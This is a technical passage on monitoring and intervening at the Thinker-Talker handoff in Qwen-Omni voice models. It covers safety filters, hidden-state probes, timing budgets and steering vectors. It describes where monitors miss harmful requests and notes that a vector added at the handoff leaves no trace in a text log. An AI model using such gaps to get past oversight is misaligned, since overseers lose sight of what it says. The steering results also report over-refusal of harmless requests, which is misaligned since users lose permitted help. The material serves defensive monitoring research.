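$$P(a_1, \ldots, a_K \mid v) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(a_k \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1}, v)$$

The text and the handoff determine these probabilities, but not which recording the user hears. If "Yes" comes out slightly slower, the input to every later step changes, which can affect the rhythm of the whole sentence.

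As a rough measure of what the text leaves open, Chen found that the released Talker's uncertainty about the next frame averaged 84 bits, given the text and the earlier frames of a real recording. The maximum is 176 bits, for 16 tokens from codebooks of 2,048 entries each. Over the 25 frames of the library answer, the average comes to about 2,100 bits. Most of this is probably inaudible detail, because encoding the same recordings on a different GPU and with another batch size changed about a quarter of the codes. The figure also overstates the Talker's uncertainty about its own speech, since the recordings came from speakers unfamiliar to the model.

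Sampling makes rare errors easy to miss. If the Talker gets a word wrong in 1% of recordings, a single test recording will almost certainly be correct, and a set of ten will include a mistake only about 10% of the time. Li and colleagues had every model pick the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, which makes results repeatable but can hide errors that occur only in some samples.

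### What would show that the Talker speaks for itself

A garbled word does not count as a new statement. The closest examples in text-to-speech research are cases in the GFlowNets study where the speech was intelligible and related to the intended text but did not match it. None of the studies described here reports a Qwen-Omni Talker making a statement of its own. A Talker could plausibly do so, however, because it is a language model, it receives much of the conversation, and its first training stage taught it to continue speech.

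To show that the Talker added something to the text, the developer would first save the exact tokens it received, in case the software showed the user a different text. Listeners who hadn't seen the reply would then write down what they heard, because a speech recognizer can invent words or correct odd ones. The addition would also have to appear in many samples, since a single recording could be chance.

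The strongest evidence would be an addition that changes with the conversation. Suppose a user mentions that the side door stays open until eight, and in an otherwise identical conversation says it stays open until nine. The experimenter forces the reply "Yes, the library closes at six" in both and generates 1,000 recordings of each. If some recordings add "but the side door is open until eight" in the first conversation and "until nine" in the second, the Talker is passing on facts that the Thinker left out. An addition that appears equally often in both, such as "Is there anything else?", is more likely a phrase learned from the training data.

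If the Talker adds no new statement in any of $n$ independent recordings, the true rate of such additions is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Finding none in a thousand recordings would put the rate below about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 cases in a million replies.

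## Monitoring at the handoff

A spoken answer can go wrong because the Thinker generates text it shouldn't, or because the Talker produces words that aren't in the Thinker's text. A developer can look for problems in four places: the Thinker's text, the vectors it passes to the Talker, the Talker's own states and codec tokens, and a transcript of the finished audio.

| Place | Model | Shows | Misses | Cost |
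|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker's text | Qwen2.5-Omni | the words of the reply | hidden states that may affect delivery; anything the Talker adds | a text filter; no access to the model's internals |
| | Qwen3-Omni | everything the Talker gets about the reply | cues from the user's audio; anything the Talker adds | the same |
| Vectors passed on | Qwen2.5-Omni | last-layer states for the prompt and the reply, including the odds of the next word | earlier layers; what the Talker does with the vectors | a small probe, labelled examples and access to the vectors |
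| | Qwen3-Omni | words, plus states for the user's audio, images and video | the Thinker's work on the answer | the same |
| Talker's states and codec tokens | Qwen2.5-Omni | speech as it forms, 50 codec tokens a second | part of the voice, which the waveform decoder adds | a new probe, or early decoding |
| | Qwen3-Omni | speech as it forms, 12.5 frames a second | why the Thinker chose the words | the same |
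| Transcript of the audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | the spoken words, apart from recognition errors | tone, voice and most noise | a speech recognizer, plus a wait for the decoder's blocks |
| | Qwen3-Omni | the same | the same | a speech recognizer, plus a wait for whole words |

### Checking text and transcripts

Most safety filters work on text, so they can check the Thinker's reply without changes to the model. For live speech, they have to start checking before the reply is complete. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter from the Qwen team whose streaming version labels each token as safe, unsafe or controversial as soon as it arrives. This version flags a reply only after two suspect tokens in a row.

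For example, if the filter mislabelled one harmless token in a thousand, at random, it would flag about 26% of harmless 300-token replies. Requiring two flagged tokens in a row would cut that to about 0.03%. Real errors probably cluster, which would make the benefit smaller.

Streaming costs some accuracy, because the filter has to judge each token without seeing the rest. On English replies, the 4B streaming version has an average F1 score of 81.8, against 83.7 for the version that reads the whole reply. (F1 combines the share of unsafe replies that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

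*SentGuard* (2026) checks each finished sentence while the model writes the next one and releases only sentences that pass. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply are, so it can raise an alarm before the harmful part appears.

The same filters can read a transcript of the finished audio, which also includes words the Talker got wrong or made up. But harm can depend on the sound as well as the words. *AudioGuard* (2026) lists imitations of a real person's voice, sounds of distress, and sexual content in a child's voice. It therefore runs one detector on the waveform and another on the transcript, then combines the results.

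### The same probe in two models

A linear probe turns a vector $z$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the number $b$, and $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer trains such a probe to detect when a reply helps with a burglary and applies it to the reply token "alarm".

In Qwen2.5-Omni, $z$ is the token embedding plus the hidden state, so the probe can score "alarm" high in instructions for breaking into the library and low in advice about a fire drill.

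In Qwen3-Omni, $z$ is only the embedding, so "alarm" gets the same score in both replies. The developer could score every token in the vocabulary once and store the results, which would make the probe a list of suspicious words. A larger classifier could read all the embeddings in order and use context, but it would be an ordinary text filter.

Qwen3-Omni's handoff contains hidden states for a spoken question. The Thinker processes audio in chunks, so many of these states exist before the user finishes speaking. A probe could use them to flag a dangerous request before the answer begins. The last positions matter most, because only they reflect the whole question.

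These states don't depend on the reply, though, so they are identical whether the Thinker refuses or helps with the burglary. To probe the answer in Qwen3-Omni, a developer has to read the reply positions at one of the Thinker's 48 layers.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the handoff is a convenient place to probe because the software already collects the vectors there, but they come only from the last layer. A developer can probe the full hidden state or an earlier layer to find what the Thinker has computed, but should probe the projected vector to find what could affect the speech.

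### Detecting harmful requests

Two studies looked for signs of harmful requests inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, paired 588 harmful requests, spoken in a synthetic voice, with harmless requests on the same subjects, such as how security teams contain malware. At layers 8, 14, 16 and 20, they took the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, then scored new requests along that direction. The AUC was a near-perfect 0.997 or higher at all four layers.

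This result probably overstates how well the probe works. The test requests covered the same kinds of harm as the training requests, and the harmless ones came from templates, so the probe could partly rely on phrasing. When Foo and Lee removed the layer 16 direction from the model's states, the model's tendency to refuse fell by 7.10 on their scale. It fell by only 1.79 when they removed a direction based on naturally written harmless requests.

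The study also suggests that typed examples could help train a monitor for speech. During spoken input, removing a direction computed from typed requests had 99% as much effect on refusals as removing the one computed from spoken requests. But the researchers didn't report how well the typed direction detects spoken requests.

Foo and Lee read the hidden states at the last position of the prompt, from layers before the last one. The vector that Qwen2.5-Omni passes to the Talker for that position comes from the last layer, so the Talker never receives the vectors they tested.

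Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, followed a similar signal through the layers of the same model. Let $\bar{h}_{\text{harm}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{safe}}$ be the average states for harmful and harmless typed requests at one layer, and let $v = \bar{h}_{\text{harm}} - \bar{h}_{\text{safe}}$. The strength of the signal for a request with hidden state $h$ is

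$$s = \frac{(h - \bar{h}_{\text{safe}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The average harmless typed request scores 0, and the average harmful one scores 1. Harmful requests that came entirely as audio, image or video stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Other requests combined two kinds of input, for example a typed question about "the thing in the image" with the key word in a picture. Their scores peaked at about 0.95 at layer 12, fell sharply and recovered to only about 0.7 in the later layers. The model refused more than 90% of the single-input requests but only about 75% of the mixed ones.

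Wang and colleagues' curves come closest to a safety test of the handoff, because Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker passes the output of the last of these layers to the Talker. An alarm threshold of 0.8, chosen on typed requests, would be below the average for harmful spoken requests but above the average for mixed ones. A monitor at the handoff would miss many of the mixed requests, which the model is most likely to answer.

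Other audio models give better evidence of how well a classifier works on new data. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to detect harmful requests from the internal states of LLaMA-Omni, an 8-billion-parameter voice model. They chose layer 21 of 32, where the states for a recording and its transcript were most alike, and averaged the states over the prompt. They trained the classifier on one set of requests in synthetic speech, and it correctly classified 93.1% of spoken requests in other test sets. It was about 120 times as fast as the next-fastest method because it reused states the model had already computed. Foo and Lee found that LLaMA-Omni refuses almost nothing, so a classifier can detect harmful requests even in a model that rarely refuses them.

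Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, found the same gap in six audio models, including Qwen2-Audio but neither Qwen-Omni model. When an attack got past a model's safety training, probes on the middle and late layers could still distinguish the request from a harmless one. Using a middle-layer detector to switch on extra safety weights cut the average share of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% on attacks from a collection left out of training. These figures measure the combined effect of the detector and the extra weights. In Qwen2-Audio, refusals of harmless requests rose by 21.9 percentage points when the weights were always on, but by only 5.3 with the detector, so the detector separated most harmless requests from harmful ones.

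Work on text models suggests that monitoring probes could raise many false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Such a probe could flag a question like "How does the library's alarm detect that someone is still inside?" A threshold chosen on one dataset also didn't carry over to another. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues more broadly that probes for malicious requests fail to generalize.

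For some risks, the voice matters more than the words. For example, a question about how many sleeping pills to take needs a different answer if a child is asking. Yang and colleagues found that signs of age fade after the early layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, so a monitor for child users should read the early layers instead of the handoff. The handoff looks more useful for detecting speaking style, which Koduru and colleagues could still identify from the layer that Qwen2.5-Omni passes to the Talker.

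### Probing the answer

All these probes read the request. The best evidence that a probe can monitor an answer as the model writes it comes from text models. *AERIC* (2026) reads hidden states that Qwen3-8B already computes while generating a reply, and is designed to flag harmful content before it appears. In a test with 63 harmful prompts, the monitoring added 2.34% to the average response time.

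*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) applied classifiers with 12.6 million parameters to only the last layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the same relative position as Qwen2.5-Omni's handoff. They had F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three sets of harmful content. Similar classifiers might well work on the reply vectors that Qwen2.5-Omni passes on, but none of the studies described here tried this. For Qwen3-Omni, the equivalent classifier would have to be inside the Thinker.

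### How much time a check has

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives enough figures to estimate when each word becomes text, when it becomes sound and when a single user hears it. The Thinker writes its first token $72 + 88 = 160$ milliseconds after the user stops speaking and then another every 13.3 milliseconds, or 75 a second. The first sound comes 234 milliseconds after the user stops speaking.

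In the library answer, eight tokens take two seconds to say. If they are evenly spaced, the user hears a new one every 250 milliseconds. For token $n$, the times in milliseconds are

$$T_{\text{written}} = 160 + 13.3\,(n-1), \qquad T_{\text{heard}} = 234 + 250\,(n-1)$$

The time available for a check on the text is the difference:

$$T_{\text{heard}} - T_{\text{written}} \approx 74 + 237\,(n-1)$$

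There is less time to check the sound. At 140 steps a second, the Talker's main network needs about 7 milliseconds for a frame. The multi-token module adds 14 and the waveform decoder 3. The Qwen team's speed calculation also includes 13 milliseconds for a Thinker token, for a total of about 37.5 milliseconds per 80-millisecond frame. The model therefore produces roughly 2.1 seconds of sound per second, far less than the 11 seconds it would produce if only the main network took time. Transcribing a word also requires the whole word, not just its first frame.

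| Word | Written | Whole word ready as sound | User starts to hear it | Time to check text | Time to check sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 160 ms | 347 ms | 234 ms | 74 ms | none |
| "library" | 200 ms | 684 ms | 984 ms | 784 ms | 300 ms |
| "six" | 240 ms | 1,022 ms | 1,734 ms | 1,494 ms | 712 ms |
| 100th token of a long reply | 1.5 s | 11.9 s | 25.0 s | 23.5 s | 13.1 s |

A monitor has the least time to catch a mistake in the first word, because the Talker starts on that word almost at once. The user begins to hear "Yes" before the model has finished generating its audio, so a transcript of the audio would come too late. A text filter has 74 milliseconds to act, or only about 61 if it waits for two suspect tokens in a row.

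By the time the sound can start, the Thinker has already written "Yes, the library closes at". It finishes the sentence 19 milliseconds later, 253 milliseconds after the question. A server could therefore check the whole answer before playing any of it, which would delay the sound by 19 milliseconds plus the time the check takes. With a 25-token opening sentence, the delay would be about 246 milliseconds plus the check.

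The Thinker finishes generating a 300-token reply after about 4.1 seconds. By then the user has heard about 16 tokens, so the text is about 284 tokens ahead of the audio.

These margins depend on the Thinker maintaining its speed while the Talker runs, and on the server holding finished audio until playback. If the server sends audio to the user's device as soon as it is ready, the server may not be able to take that audio back.

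A busier system leaves more time to check the first word because the Talker starts more slowly. With six users, the gap between the first token and the first sound grows from 74 to 399 milliseconds, but the user also waits 1,172 milliseconds for the answer to begin.

### Reading the Talker during speech

A check on the Talker could catch errors that aren't in the text, and it can run before the waveform is ready. The simplest version applies the timing check for overlong speech to the Talker's frame count.

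*XBot-Omni* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) shows that another module can use the Talker's hidden states while the Talker speaks. It adds a third part, the Actor, to a Thinker-Talker model to control a robot's body and face. The Talker follows the design of Qwen3.5-Omni. The Actor reads the Talker's hidden states directly, so it can start planning a movement before there is any audio to analyse. The robot's first movement came within 527 milliseconds half of the time.

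To point at an apple while the Talker says "the apple is right there", the Actor has to know which word the Talker has reached. A small network turns the Talker's state at step $n$ into a vector $q_n$. Each text position $i$ gets a vector $k_i$, based on the Thinker's hidden state and the text there. The match between them is

$$\ell_{n,i} = \alpha\, q_n \cdot k_i$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive scaling factor. The Actor combines these scores with its previous estimate, on the assumption that speech either stays at the same word or moves forward. In training, the network learned the correct positions from recordings that software had aligned with their text.

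A developer could adapt this method to check whether the Talker is following the text. If the speech ended while the estimate was still at "library", for example, the Talker probably left out the closing time. But Gu and colleagues built the method for gestures, and its estimate never moves backwards, so it would hide a repeated phrase. It would also assign a place in the text to words the Talker had made up. A monitor would need training on faulty speech and a way to report that the speech matches nothing in the text.

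### Getting access to the vectors

The transformers library is the easiest way to run experiments. The combined `generate()` function for Qwen2.5-Omni collects the Thinker's hidden states internally but returns only the text and the waveform. To get the states for every layer and position, a developer can call the Thinker's own `generate()` with `output_hidden_states` and `return_dict_in_generate` enabled.

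For Qwen3-Omni, saving the input vector and the outputs of 48 layers takes about 200 kilobytes of memory per position, or 2 gigabytes for a prompt of 10,000 positions. A hook, a short function that runs whenever a chosen layer does, can save just that layer's output, which takes only about 4 kilobytes per position.

vLLM-Omni, the part of the vLLM project that serves models like Qwen3-Omni, runs the Thinker, the Talker and the waveform decoder as separate stages, with components called connectors moving data between them. According to Red Hat, stages on the same machine exchange data through shared memory by default, and only a small reference to the data travels separately. A monitor on a live service could read the data there without changing either model. During a Qwen3-Omni reply, though, the connector carries only embeddings, so the monitor would provide no more information about the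 answer than a text filter does.

To probe the answer, the developer has to add code to the Thinker stage, where it can interfere with two of vLLM's speed-ups. The first, CUDA graphs, records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it without running the Python code, so an ordinary Python hook would not run during the replay. The developer can make the probe part of the recorded sequence or switch the graphs off for the Thinker. Switching them off could reduce throughput considerably. In vLLM's test with 64 simultaneous requests, using graphs in all three stages raised throughput from 2.2 to 8.6 requests a second.

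The second speed-up is caching. When conversations begin with the same system prompt, vLLM-Omni reuses the Thinker's earlier computation for it. It also keeps a separate cache of the hidden states that pass between stages. The Thinker doesn't recompute the reused part, so a hook captures nothing there. A probe that needs those positions should read the cached states or save its own earlier results.

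A probe can also slow the model down by copying data from it. When vLLM moved transfer preparation out of the main loop, the GPU's idle time between Talker steps fell from about 2.8 milliseconds to about 0.04 milliseconds. A probe that runs on the GPU and sends out a single score avoids most of this copying.

The server can also be set to run without asynchronous chunks. The Talker then waits until the Thinker has finished the reply, which makes it easier to check the whole text before it is spoken. In the same test, turning off asynchronous chunks raised the average wait for the first sound from 655 to 2,790 milliseconds.

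If an audit can wait until after the conversation, the developer can save the user's input and the exact tokens of the reply, then recompute the hidden states later instead of storing them. To check what the user heard, the developer should also save the codec tokens or the audio.

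## Intervening at the handoff

When a monitor finds a problem in a Qwen3-Omni reply, the simplest way to change what the user hears is to change the text on its way from the Thinker to the Talker. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* lists this as a benefit of the new handoff and says outside modules such as retrieval systems (which look up documents), function calls (which run other software) and safety filters could do it.

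### Changing the text in Qwen3-Omni

Suppose the library has extended its hours and now closes at seven, but the Thinker still writes "Yes, the library closes at six." A retrieval module could correct the answer in four steps:

1. The server holds the Thinker's tokens in a buffer instead of sending them straight to the Talker.
2. The module looks up the opening hours and returns a corrected sentence.
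3. The server splits the new sentence into tokens, looks up their embeddings and passes those to the Talker.
4. The server puts the corrected sentence into the conversation history and has the Thinker recompute its stored states from the first changed token onwards.

The first three steps are enough for the Talker, which receives the embedding of "seven" in place of "six". Nothing in the reply's vectors shows that the Thinker generated something else. The fourth step is for the rest of the conversation. Without it, the Thinker's record still contains "six", and its later replies may support that answer when the user asks, "Are you sure?"

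Swapping one word isn't always enough. The user asked whether the library closes at six, so "Yes, the library closes at seven" is a confusing reply, and the module should also change "Yes" to "No". If the Thinker had added "so you have an hour left", the swap would make that clause wrong too. A module that rewrites whole sentences avoids most of these problems, but it has to wait for the Thinker to finish each sentence.

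The same route can prepare text for reading aloud. The server could show "Wed 1st" on the screen and send "Wednesday the first" to the Talker, which would prevent one of the misreadings described earlier. The developer should then keep both versions, because the text on the screen differs from what the Talker received.

Separate system prompts give developers a second control. The Thinker's prompt sets the style of the written reply, for example "Answer in one short sentence", and the Talker's prompt sets the style of the speech, for example "Speak slowly and calmly". Changing the Talker's prompt doesn't change the words, because the Talker sends nothing back to the Thinker. It is less certain how closely the Talker follows its prompt. Qwen3-Omni did poorly on *VocalBench-zh* when asked for a particular speed or emotion, though the benchmark put these requests in the user's message, not the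 Talker's prompt.

### The same edit in Qwen2.5-Omni

Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker receives the sum of a token embedding and a hidden state for each word. If the server replaces only the word, the embedding changes but the hidden state doesn't. For the seventh token, the Talker then gets

$$v_7' = e(\text{seven}) + h_7^{\text{six}}$$

where $h_7^{\text{six}}$ is the state that the Thinker computed with "six" as its input. The full stop is affected too, because its hidden state also depends on the word before it.

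The server can fix this by running the Thinker again on the corrected text. It keeps the stored computation up to "at", feeds in "seven" and the full stop, and collects the new hidden states. The Thinker doesn't have to generate any text, so it can process both tokens in a single pass.

| Token | Original vector | Only the word replaced | Thinker run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at" | $e(\text{at}) + h_6$ | the same | the same |
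| "six" or "seven" | $e(\text{six}) + h_7^{\text{six}}$ | $e(\text{seven}) + h_7^{\text{six}}$ | $e(\text{seven}) + h_7^{\text{seven}}$ |
| "." | $e(\text{.}) + h_8^{\text{six}}$ | $e(\text{.}) + h_8^{\text{six}}$ | $e(\text{.}) + h_8^{\text{seven}}$ |

Even the second run leaves a trace of the old answer. The vector for "at" comes before the edit, so it still contains the Thinker's high probability for "six". This is probably harmless, because the Talker learned from recorded dialogues, where the Thinker must often have given the actual next word a low probability. A hidden state for "six" added to the embedding of "seven" is a more unusual input, because it never occurs when the model runs normally.

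None of the studies described here tested the Talker's output when given the mixed vector. The output might well be "seven", because the embedding identifies the word. The mismatch should matter more when an edit reverses the meaning. If the Thinker answers "Yes" to give good news and a filter changes it to "No" without running the Thinker again, the Talker gets the embedding for "No" with states computed for the good news.

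Edits that change the length of the reply always need the second run. If "six" becomes "half past seven", the new tokens have no hidden states until the Thinker processes them.

### Adding a vector to the handoff

Text edits change the words. To change the delivery and keep the words, a developer could steer the handoff by adding a vector $d$ to each vector that the Thinker passes on. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker's input at step $k$ becomes

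$$W\,(c(a_{k-1}) + v_k + d) + b = x_k + W d$$

Adding $d$ to the Talker's copy of the hidden state changes the Talker's input by $Wd$, regardless of the word or the previous codec token. The text stays the same because the Thinker picks its next word from its own copy of the hidden state. A log of the text would therefore not reveal the steering, whether a developer or an attacker added $d$.

Most of a badly chosen $d$ would be wasted, since the projection discards three quarters of the dimensions. A developer who already knows the change $u$ they want in the Talker's 896 numbers can find the smallest $d$ that produces it:

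$$d = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} u$$

This works if the rows of $W$ are independent. Adding $u$ directly after the projection is simpler and has the same effect, so steering the handoff is equivalent to steering the Talker's input. The formula is exact only for a linear projection like this one. If a projection has a nonlinear step, the same $d$ has different effects on different words.

The schedule also limits the effect because the Talker takes in only one reply vector per codec token. In the library answer, $d$ would enter at only eight of about 100 steps. The Talker can still draw on those steps later, but a developer who wants a lasting effect may have to add $d$ to the padding vectors too.

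A steering vector is usually the difference between two averages, like the directions for harmful requests described earlier. *CoCoEmo* (2026), a steering method for text-to-speech programs, compares emotional recordings with neutral ones by the same speaker. It can also mix emotions by adding several vectors in chosen proportions. For Qwen2.5-Omni's handoff, a developer could force the model to give the same reply in many sarcastic and many sincere conversations, then take the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups.

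If a developer adds $d$ to the Thinker's hidden states at layer 15, the change carries through every later layer and can alter both the choice of words and the state that Qwen2.5-Omni passes to the Talker. In Qwen3-Omni, steering the reply's hidden states can affect the speech only through the words. Steering the hidden states for the user's audio can also affect the Talker directly, but only at or before the layer whose states the Thinker passes on, which is probably layer 24.

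| Method | Changes the text? | Changes the speech? | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing text before the Talker gets it | yes | the words, and any delivery that follows from them | wrong facts, forbidden content, awkward notation |
| Talker's system prompt (Qwen3-Omni) | no | the speaking style | a fixed style for a whole service |
| Adding a vector at the handoff | no | the delivery, and possibly the words by accident | changing the tone of a fixed reply; experiments |
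| Steering inside the Thinker | yes | both models through the words; Qwen2.5-Omni also through the hidden states | refusals and the general attitude of a reply |

### Steering experiments that measured speech

The most relevant experiment, in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026), steers Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from inside the Thinker. The researchers played neutral recordings to the model and told it to repeat them in an angry, happy, sad or surprised voice. They looked for neurons (individual units in each layer) that were active more often for one emotion than for the others. They selected 0.5% of the neurons for each emotion, most of them around layers 11 to 15, and doubled their activity while the model replied.

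Without steering, one automatic judge detected the requested emotion in 25.1% of the replies and another in 11.9%. Steering raised these figures by 4.3 and 3.6 percentage points. Amplifying neurons for a different emotion had almost no effect on average, so the gain didn't come just from disturbing the model. Twenty listeners compared 100 pairs of recordings and chose the steered one as the better match 62% of the time and the original 27%.

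As a side effect, the word error rate rose from 19.0% to 29.7%, while the estimated naturalness of the speech hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues calculated the error rate from the text the model wrote, not from a transcript of the audio, so the steering had made the Thinker write something other than the sentence it was supposed to repeat. With weaker steering, the rate stayed close to normal, but the gains were 2 points or less. When they tripled the neurons' activity instead of doubling it, the gains rose to 8.9 and 20.7 points, but the word error rate reached 204%, or about two errors for every word in the original sentence.

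The larger of those two gains came from the judge that the team had included because it might be more sensitive to wording. Some of the apparent emotion may therefore have come from the new words rather than the voice.

The team also tried the method in the model's "speech synthesis module", but doesn't say whether this means the Talker. Emotion match rose by 0.1 points according to one judge and fell by 0.4 according to the other. This suggests that amplifying a few neurons there has little effect, but the experiment didn't test what happens when the module receives different vectors from the Thinker. Word error rate also barely changed, but this doesn't show that the spoken words were intact. The text doesn't depend on the synthesis module, so a rate computed from the text would miss any words lost from the speech.

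In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) did check the spoken words, but in another model, Moshi, a speech model from Kyutai that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli forced Moshi to say 720 emotionally neutral sentences, added an emotion vector at layers 0, 8 and 24, and transcribed the audio. Because the text was fixed, this is the closest available comparison to steering at the handoff. A classifier scored each recording from 0 to 1 for the requested emotion.

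| Emotion | Score before steering | Score after | Score of real emotional speech | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.717 | 32.2% |
| Happy | 0.163 | 0.481 | 0.633 | 61.8% |
| Sad | 0.035 | 0.650 | 0.448 | 51.4% |
| Surprised | 0.004 | 0.136 | 0.458 | 71.5% |

The word error rate was already high before steering, at 24.3%, partly because Kuli used a compressed version of the model. With random vectors of the same size, it stayed between 21% and 29%, so most of the damage came from the emotion vectors. For a voice assistant, this is worse than the drift in Qwen2.5-Omni, because the speech loses words while the written reply stays correct.

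Only the sadness vector worked as intended. The vectors for anger and surprise made Moshi sound happy more than angry or surprised, because the anger, surprise and happiness vectors point in similar directions. Removing half of what the emotion vectors had in common raised the score for anger from 0.18 to 0.29 and brought word errors back to normal, but it made surprise worse. Yet a probe could distinguish anger, happiness and surprise about two thirds of the time at layers 8 and 24, compared with one third by chance. So even if a probe succeeds at Qwen2.5-Omni's handoff, a steering vector for the same property might not work.

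Steering even later, in the decoder that turns codes into sound, looks less promising. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) compares steering in a speech language model, which does a similar job to the Talker, with steering in the decoder after it. According to Kuli's summary, emotion and speaker identity are entangled in the decoder, so steering there generalizes poorly to new voices.

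### Steering experiments that measured only text

Refusal is easier to steer than emotion, at least in writing. Wang and colleagues added a refusal vector at layers 15 to 17 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They calculated the vector from several kinds of input to capture what refusals have in common across text, sound and pictures. They tested it on their own mixed requests, which combine text with an image, a recording or a video.

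| Strength of steering | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 78.9% | 95.2% |
| 0.02 | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 82.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 46.2% |

At the lowest intervention strength, the model refused far more harmful requests with little downside. At the highest, it refused more than half of the harmless ones. The team then trained small networks to set the strength for each request. On one set of spoken requests, this raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 81.7% to 96.7%, but the model still answered fewer harmless ones, down from 86.0% to 76.0%.

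How well the vector blocks attacks also depends on the examples used to calculate it. *SARSteer* (2025) compares two refusal vectors in Qwen2-Audio, one calculated from harmful requests and one from safe requests. Attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time with the first and 27.6% with the second, while the model answered about the same share of harmless requests with either.

Other experiments change how well the Thinker recognizes the user's emotion. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) reports silencing 0.5% of Qwen2.5-Omni's neurons, chosen for one emotion at a time. Accuracy on that emotion fell by 13.5 points, while amplifying the same neurons raised it by only 2.7. These neurons cluster in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22, mostly outside the range that mattered for producing emotional speech.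 Recognizing sadness in a user's voice and replying in a sad voice may depend on different parts of the Thinker.

Such neurons also differ between languages. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026), the sets found separately in different languages barely overlapped. Of the four models tested, Qwen2.5-Omni shared the least emotion-related activity across languages, about 30%. A developer who tunes a steering method on English speech should test it again in Mandarin.

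None of these experiments intervenes on the handoff itself, and none steers Qwen3-Omni. The experiment described earlier patched Qwen3-Omni's audio states, but it measured written answers.

### Limits of a late change

A word can be changed only until the Talker takes it in, which can be well before the Talker says it. Once the Talker has processed the vector for "six", for example, replacing that vector in the buffer has no effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker processes the vector more than a second before the user hears the word.

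By the earlier timing estimates, a server running Qwen3-Omni has about 1.5 seconds to stop "six" from being heard. But if the Talker takes in one text token per frame, the server has only about 0.18 seconds after the Thinker writes "six" to replace it without redoing any of the Talker's work. The deadline for "Yes", which is also wrong in this example, is even tighter.

A server that misses the deadline could still rewind the Talker. It would discard the audio the user hasn't heard, then run the Talker again with the corrected text, continuing from the codec tokens already played. The Talker might then say "seven" in the same voice and at the same pace. None of the studies described here tests this. If the correction changed the start of the sentence, the Talker would be continuing from sounds that no longer match its text.

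The server can't take back audio that has already played. If the user has heard "six", the only remedy is a spoken correction, such as "Sorry, it closes at seven."

Editing the text doesn't set the tone of the speech. If a filter replaces a cheerful answer with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the Talker still determines how apologetic the speech sounds. The Talker can also misread the new sentence aloud, and the filter can't catch the error because it runs before any speech is generated.

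In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker also receives the hidden states for the user's spoken question, which a filter on the reply doesn't change. These states may carry the speaker's timbre, so a filter that changes only words can't be relied on to stop the Talker from imitating a voice. In the library example, they may also contain the word "six" from the question, though whether that could stop the Talker from saying "seven" is unknown. A developer could replace these states with ones from a neutral recording or remove them, but either change might give the Talker a kind of input that wasn't in its training data.
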